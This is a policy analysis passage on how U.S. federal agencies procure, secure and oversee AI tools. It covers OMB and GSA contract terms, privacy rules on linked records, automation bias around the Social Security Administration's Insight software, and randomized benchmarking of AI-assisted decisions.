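A contractor usually sells the use of a system without disclosing how it works, as the company behind COMPAS did. If a claimant asks why the system gave her a particular score, the agency may not have the information, or it may have agreed not to share it. Engstrom and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security once reported that it could not explain the failure rates of its iris scanners because of the "proprietary technology being used". An agency should settle what the vendor must disclose before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

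In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), OMB set binding rules for AI contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and for older contracts that they renew after that date. National security systems are exempt. Agencies must include contract terms on intellectual property, privacy, switching to another vendor, and regular testing. When agencies run their own tests, they must choose the data and should keep it hidden from the vendor, so that the vendor cannot tune the system to pass. Vendors must either allow the access and time needed for independent testing or do the testing themselves under close supervision.

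The instructions are weaker on explanation. Agencies are only "encouraged, where appropriate" to prioritize documentation that makes a system transparent and explainable. For high-impact uses, they should ask for enough detail to complete an impact assessment. A contract also must not stop an agency from disclosing the vendor's test methods and results internally, but Vought did not protect disclosure outside the government. An agency could probably follow all the mandatory procurement terms and still be unable to show a claimant how the system treated her case. It needs a term allowing it to disclose the main factors behind a decision to the person affected and, if necessary, to a court under seal.

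The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has gone further for large language models with a new standard clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause lets the government test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model notably more biased, less safe or less accurate. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come.

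Standard commercial terms often restrict what a customer can do or reveal. GSA's AI contract clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But the clause applies only where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, so it would not cover a conventional model that scores tax returns or benefit claims.

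GSA's proposed clause could also let contractors keep some information secret. GSA widened the definition of a contractor's "Background Data" to include proprietary material that predates the contract or that the contractor developed independently. It also excluded "technical system-level generated information" from the definition of the system's outputs. That information might include some logs that an agency would need to reconstruct a decision. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the June 2026 draft had a trade-secret exception to the duty to supply documentation. An agency with such an exception in its contract would have to negotiate separately for whatever it must tell claimants.

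### Data quality

The Statement treats data, privacy and security separately. Data quality is about whether records are accurate, complete and suited to the task. Privacy is about whether the agency may collect, use or share them, and security is about keeping out people who have no right to see or change them. An agency can do well on one and badly on another. It might, for example, secure a database that contains wrong birth dates, or misuse accurate records that nobody has hacked.

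By one estimate, the Social Security Administration had more than 14 petabytes (14 million gigabytes) of data in roughly 200 separate databases. Much of the software that used them was written in COBOL, an old programming language. Staff must work out which entries refer to the same person before a model can be trained on these records. If a woman appears under her maiden name in one database and her married name in another, the software may treat her as two people, each with only part of her work history.

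Data can also arrive in inconsistent or incomplete form. Medical records reach the agency as PDF files with no common layout, and the Internal Revenue Service still receives paper returns with information missing. An agency can require standard fields, but it may lose useful detail. For instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could replace the free text in its consumer complaint form with menus, but then a driver could not describe a defect that the menus left out.

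### Privacy and linked records

Agencies have a strong incentive to reuse data they already hold because Paperwork Reduction Act clearance to collect more may take six to nine months, according to Brookings. But according to Engstrom and colleagues, the Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to get information from the person concerned where possible, prohibits them from using it for a secondary purpose without consent, and significantly limits linking datasets across agencies.

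A benefits agency looking for recipients who earn too much to qualify has to guess from indirect signs if it has only its own claim files. Linking those files to another agency's wage records would help it catch more violations and question fewer innocent people. But its staff could then see each recipient's employers and pay, information that recipients gave the government for a different purpose. The combined data may also reveal things that neither set contains, such as a gap in wages that might suggest an illness. Coglianese warned that algorithms can infer traits people would rather keep private. Linking can also introduce bias if one source covers some groups more fully than others.

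Some matches will be wrong. If the agency matches five million people and one match in 1,000 is mistaken, 5,000 people will have someone else's wages on their file. Under the Privacy Act's rules on computer matching, an agency generally has to verify the information independently before it acts against someone, and must give that person notice and a chance to contest the finding. The agency can skip the independent check for some information about benefits if there is a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate. These rules protect people from bad matches, but do little for those who are matched correctly and didn't want the agencies to share their records.

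The Act also has a large exception for "routine uses", which lets an agency share records without consent if it describes the use in a Federal Register notice. Few of the people affected are likely to read the notice. In practice, the Act often requires an agency to announce that it is linking records but does not stop it from doing so.

Technical measures can reduce the conflict. The Department of Veterans Affairs used cryptographic hashes, which replace data with a scrambled code, to hide sensitive information that it shared with the AI company DeepMind. Because the same input always gives the same code, two agencies could match hashed identity numbers without exchanging the numbers. But the rest of a record may still identify someone, for example if it describes a rare disease in a small town.

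Another risk is that contractors might use agency data to improve their own products. Vought requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. He also wants each agency's senior privacy official involved from the planning stage, before the choice of product determines what data the agency will hand over. According to Brookings, the Government Accountability Office nevertheless found that OMB's AI guidance does not fully address privacy, and recommended that OMB share known risks and ways to audit models for them.

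### Security

Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information. The agency must run a security program, with procedures for reporting breaches and disposing of data. An AI system that operates as an information system also needs an authorization to operate, which means a senior official must accept it as secure enough before the agency uses it. This also applies to systems that a contractor runs for the agency.

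In 2019, hackers stole the border agency's images of travelers. People harmed by such a breach may have little recourse. Engstrom and colleagues write that agencies face civil suits for security failures, but they add in a note that, on the conventional view, agencies are liable only if they disclose data intentionally, though some courts have allowed negligence claims.

Agencies need to protect the model as well as the data. An attacker who knows the technical details of a face recognition system might evade a no-fly list or make the system match an innocent traveler to it. This risk, like the risk that people will game enforcement tools, is a good reason to withhold technical details from the public, but not from the agency's own testers.

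Authorization suits AI poorly because it relies on an assessment at one point in time, while a vendor may update its model every few weeks. Major changes typically trigger a new assessment, but the agency has to know about them. Vought only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features. GSA's seven-day rule is stricter, but it covers changes for the worse, and a vendor may not realize that an update has introduced a weakness.

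A thief who breaks into a combined database gets all the linked records at once. The Social Security Administration's 200 databases make it harder to train a model, but keeping them separate may limit the damage from a single break-in. An agency that merges its records to improve accuracy should therefore budget for stronger security at the same time, and should link only the fields that measurably improve the tool.

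## Human decision-making and oversight

The Statement's heading on decisional authority concerns how much of a decision an agency has left to an AI system. A human signature is not enough to show this. Suppose a program drafts a denial of benefits and an official signs it. The official made the decision if she read the file and reached the same view, but in practice the program made it if she had forty more drafts to sign and read only the summary.

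Nevada has been developing a tool of this kind for unemployment appeals. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a Google system that analyzes hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends a decision, reportedly cutting the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials stress that a person reviews every recommendation. But five minutes is probably too short to read a hearing transcript, so the reviewer may only be checking that the recommendation looks reasonable.

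The government remains legally responsible for decisions it makes with AI. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT to classify grants as related to diversity, equity and inclusion, then terminated grants based on the results. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, a court refused to let the government blame ChatGPT. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". FedScoop reported that agencies had to assess an AI system's output and its risks whether or not a person oversaw the decision.

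The Statement has no test for when an agency has delegated too much, but Coglianese's report to the Conference comes closer to providing one.

### Coglianese's framework

Coglianese advises agencies to check first whether machine learning could do the task. The goal has to be precise enough to express mathematically, so it isn't enough for officials to agree that a decision should be "reasonable" without agreeing on what that means. Reading a handwritten address is precise enough, but deciding claims "accurately and fairly" is not until someone defines fairness and says how much accuracy to give up for it. A precise goal can also be the wrong one. Federal regulators once judged medicine packaging by how well it resisted children, and adults found the containers so hard to open that many left them open.

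The agency also needs data on many similar cases. It may have enough X-rays to assess miners' claims for black lung benefits, but an asylum seeker's "well-founded fear" of persecution can depend on circumstances that never recur. Finally, the data must reflect current conditions. A model trained on ordinary years may forecast employment badly in a pandemic, though human forecasters may do no better.

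If a task meets these conditions, the agency should compare the tool with the people who do the work now. Coglianese would look first at accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, then at how the tool treats the people it directly affects, and finally at its effects on everyone else. He suggests giving each option a plus, a minus or something in between on each criterion. This makes the trade-offs easier to see, but officials still have to decide for each task whether, for example, a plus for speed outweighs a minus for fairness. The Postal Service might accept a few more missorted letters in return for large savings, but a safety regulator looking for dangerous oil rigs should not make that trade.

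Coglianese also classifies tools by the stakes and by the algorithm's role. The algorithm's output can be an input, which is one factor an official considers; a default, which takes effect unless an official overrides it; or a decision, which is final unless a court intervenes. The examples about mail, passwords and sentencing in the table below are his.

| | Input | Default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
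| Low stakes | Forecast of an office's paper needs | Sorting mail | Resetting a staff password |
| High stakes | Risk score that a judge considers in sentencing | Denial of a disability claim unless an official objects | Denial of a disability claim with no official involved |

Sorting mail is an easy case for AI because the task is precise, examples are plentiful, and a postal worker can redirect a letter that the system misreads.

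A disability claim is much harder. The Social Security Administration has at least defined the task unusually well, with a decision tree that covers about 2,000 types of case, according to Engstrom and colleagues. It also has plenty of data, since it received more than 2.5 million claims in 2016. But its past decisions are a poor guide to correct ones, because some of its judges granted benefits over 90% of the time and others under 10%. A model trained on those decisions would learn a mix of the judges' habits. The agency also relied on an outdated dictionary of occupations, last updated in the late 1990s, to work out which jobs a claimant could still do.

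The agency has mostly used machine learning to inform human decisions. One model picks out new claims that are likely to succeed and sends them to a special unit for quick processing. Since 2010, examiners there have been able to grant a claim without consulting a medical expert, but they must consult one before denying it. This asymmetry is sensible because an examiner can still catch the mistake if the model picks out a weak claim, and a strong claim that it misses just waits in the ordinary queue. If a system denied claims by default, claimants would have to catch its mistakes themselves, and they may be too ill to appeal.

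Coglianese thinks that if a tool is much more accurate than people, an agency has even more reason to use it when the stakes are high. But he designed the matrix to measure an agency's risk of lawsuits and controversy, which can differ from the risk of harm. People who have lost their income may be unable to sue, so a bad tool could hurt many of them with little legal risk to the agency.

Which column a tool belongs in also depends on how officials behave, because a default that nobody overrides is effectively a decision. If officials accept 99% of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking them. An agency could find out by giving officials some test files with recommendations it knows are wrong.

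### Human inconsistency and repeated errors

Coglianese argues more broadly that agencies should compare algorithms with real officials, who get tired and have biases of their own. There is plenty of evidence of these failings besides the judges' grant rates. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 agencies handled nearly half of food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. In June 2026 the Social Security Administration's inspector general found errors in 168 of 225 cases in which the agency had considered suspending benefits as a penalty, according to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*. Both employees and computer systems had made the errors, so the audit doesn't measure human error alone.

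The main reply is that a faulty system repeats the same mistake in every case it affects, while people's mistakes vary. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 applicants for unemployment benefits of fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. It wrongly accused far more people than one careless investigator could have. A harsh judge also does less harm if the claimant can appeal to someone with different habits.

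Automation may still be the better choice because a single system is easier to correct. But the agency has to find the error first, and the people using the tool may not notice it.

### Automation bias and Insight

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer too readily to a machine's output. It could arise with Insight, the Social Security Administration's software for checking draft disability decisions, if adjudicators assume that a draft is sound because it raises no warnings. Engstrom and colleagues warned that adjudicators might, over time, work mainly to satisfy the software and neglect errors that it cannot detect. Heavy caseloads make this more likely.

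The Social Security Administration uses Insight software both when judges decide claims after hearings and when its Appeals Council reviews those decisions. In *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), the agency's inspector general explained that analysts use Insight in recommending whether to affirm, modify, reverse or send back a judge's decision. If staff at both levels rely on the same warnings, they may both miss an error that Insight does not flag, and the appeal would then give less protection than it appears to.

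At the hearing level, staff had to run Insight on decisions fully in the claimant's favor but could choose whether to run it on denials. This seems backwards from the claimant's point of view. One possible justification is that claimants can appeal denials but have no reason to appeal decisions they won.

People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a good tool. In the inspector general's survey, 20% of respondents said the errors that Insight flagged were inaccurate, and only 30% said it made their work faster. The 20% is a share of users, so it doesn't measure how often Insight was wrong. But the agency included a warning if it was over 80% accurate, so nearly one in five could be wrong. If the software that reads scanned documents mistakes one impairment for another, it can set off several false warnings at once. An adjudicator who has just dismissed several false warnings might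 reasonably pay less attention to the next one.

Another 35% of respondents said they had no way to give feedback when Insight needed improvement. Without a way to report false warnings, adjudicators can't help fix the tool and are more likely to ignore it.

Poor training can have a similar effect. Connecticut introduced a rule-based bot, which did not use machine learning, to identify food assistance renewals that needed no further checking. The average time to a decision increased. Officials thought that workers mistrusted the bot, partly because they lacked training, and duplicated its work. Some workers thought the bot's requests for review came from a colleague who was shirking.

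But ignoring a tool is sometimes the right choice. The Patent and Trademark Office dropped a search tool after finding that it helped only examiners with a background in computer science. To tell sensible skepticism from stubbornness, an agency needs to know whether people do better with or without the tool.

### Internal and external oversight

Internal oversight is the agency's own work, such as testing a tool before use, monitoring its results and auditing it. Agency staff can see all the cases and fix a fault quickly, but they may be reluctant to criticize a system their managers paid for. External oversight comes from courts, Congress and the public. Outsiders are more independent, but they mostly learn about problems from the agency's disclosures or from complaints.

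Individual appeals are particularly bad at revealing systematic errors. Suppose a tool misreads one medical form and causes an agency to deny 1,000 valid claims. If 100 of those claimants appeal and the agency divides their cases evenly among 50 judges, each judge sees two. The judges may correctly reverse every denial they see without having reason to suspect a fault in the software. The 900 claimants who don't appeal get nothing. If the tool also wrongly grants some claims, no claimant will appeal those.

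Courts apply the due process test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to one case at a time. The law professor Danielle Citron argues that this neglects the scale at which algorithms operate. A thorough review of a tool might cost far too much to justify for one claim but very little per claim if the tool handles a million.

Ho and colleagues argue that *Mathews* already implies a duty to evaluate, since nobody can weigh the risk of error without measuring it. They think an agency that adopts AI for benefits programs without evaluating it probably violates due process. Courts could then demand internal testing, though this is more an argument about what the law should require than a settled rule. Hearings would still matter, because claimants also value being heard and having someone explain the law to them.

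### Benchmarking

Engstrom and colleagues proposed that agencies use benchmarking, in which they decide a random set of cases without the AI tool and compare the results with AI-assisted decisions. For Insight, it could work like this:

1. The agency picks 2,000 new cases at random and divides them by lottery into two groups of 1,000.
2. Adjudicators decide one group with Insight switched on and the other with it switched off.
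3. Experienced reviewers check every decision without knowing which group it came from.
4. The agency compares the errors in each group, separating the kinds that Insight checks for from the rest.

Suppose the reviewers find at most one error in each decision, with these totals:

| Errors | Without Insight | With Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that Insight checks for | 70 | 20 |
| Other kinds | 50 | 70 |
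| Total | 120 | 90 |

Insight has cut total errors by a quarter, so the agency should probably keep it. But other kinds of errors have risen from 50 to 70, which may be a sign of automation bias or just luck. If Insight had no effect on those errors, a difference at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time. The agency could repeat the test with more cases and, if the pattern held, add warnings for the errors that people had started to miss.

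Random assignment is essential for measuring a tool's effect. The Social Security Administration had another tool, which suggested that adjudicators take their cases in an order that grouped similar ones together. The agency reported a 12% reduction in processing time, but the adjudicators who chose to use the tool may have been more motivated to begin with. Random assignment would remove that problem.

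Coglianese suggests a different test, running the algorithm alongside human decision-makers for a while, which is a good way to compare its answers with theirs. But if the officials don't see the algorithm's output, the trial can't show how that output would change their behavior, so it may miss automation bias.

Reviewers in a benchmarking exercise may disagree about the right decision, as the judges evidently did, so an agency should have several people check some of the same cases. Adjudicators who have used a tool for years may also have lost the skill to work without it, which would make the tool look better than it is. The best time to start benchmarking is therefore when the agency introduces the tool. For an enforcement agency such as the SEC, the random set would consist of investigations conducted without risk scores. Some would waste investigators' time, but they could uncover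 violations the model would have missed and provide new data for training it.

### An oversight board

Engstrom and colleagues also suggested an AI oversight board, either within each agency or as a separate agency that oversees all the others. Technologists, lawyers and agency representatives would monitor and investigate AI tools and recommend changes. An internal board would know the agency's work better, but its members might have to criticize their own superiors. A separate board would be more independent but would have to monitor thousands of tools.

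A board can consider questions that an experiment cannot answer, such as whether an agency should use face recognition at all. It also suits tools that handle too few cases for a useful comparison. But the proposed board could only make recommendations, and without test results it would depend heavily on what the agency told it. For a tool that handles many similar cases, benchmarking is the better first step. A board could then choose which tools to benchmark and make sure the agency didn't hide a bad result.

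### Evaluation in practice

*A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration*, by Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Daniel Ho, discusses how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published it in November 2026.

Agencies' own records suggest they need help with testing and monitoring their AI systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally of the 2025 inventories, covers 445 high-impact systems. Agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was established for 45 of these and in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318. For ongoing monitoring, the figures were 40, 87 and 318. An outsider could therefore confirm established testing for only about one system in ten, though some of the 318 may have had unrecorded tests, and the tally had to fit agencies' varied answers into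 common categories.

Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the risk controls in OMB's M-25-21 to their high-impact AI. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that some parts of the Justice Department had not completed the required assessments but said the work was in progress. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that it was extremely difficult to tell how good the department's tools were or who was auditing them.

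Some contracts forbid evaluation. Ho and Martin describe a law school, with its own experts on AI governance, that licensed an AI platform on terms that barred any "test or review" of it. OMB's contracting rules should prevent this in new federal contracts, since they require terms on regular testing.

Agencies also need to keep testing a model while they use it, as Wisconsin's experience shows. During the pandemic, its unemployment agency worked with Google to train a model on past decisions. The model could release a claim that was on hold or leave it for a person, but it couldn't deny one. An official later said it had made "no mistakes". State auditors found that the agency had tested the model only at the start, and projected weekly error rates ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% over its six months of use. Under a federal measure of decision quality, 29% to 33% of cases had faults, but that measure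 also counts procedural faults such as inadequate explanations. It is therefore unclear whether the model did better or worse than people. The agency could have compared them by having people decide a random set of cases without the model.

Ho and colleagues think the Internal Revenue Service's telephone help line is a better example. In 1987 Congress's audit office found that the line gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, but callers were waiting longer. Under the agency's own target, nearly three in ten people trying to reach an employee would not get through. The trade-off was at least visible because the agency measured access as well as accuracy.

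Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, argues that people debating government AI focus on the number of tools and their risks, and neglect whether the tools improve people's experience of government. Eligible Americans go without more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. A benchmark based on completed decisions would exclude anyone who gave up before applying, so an agency testing a benefits tool should also count how many eligible people apply and how many finish.
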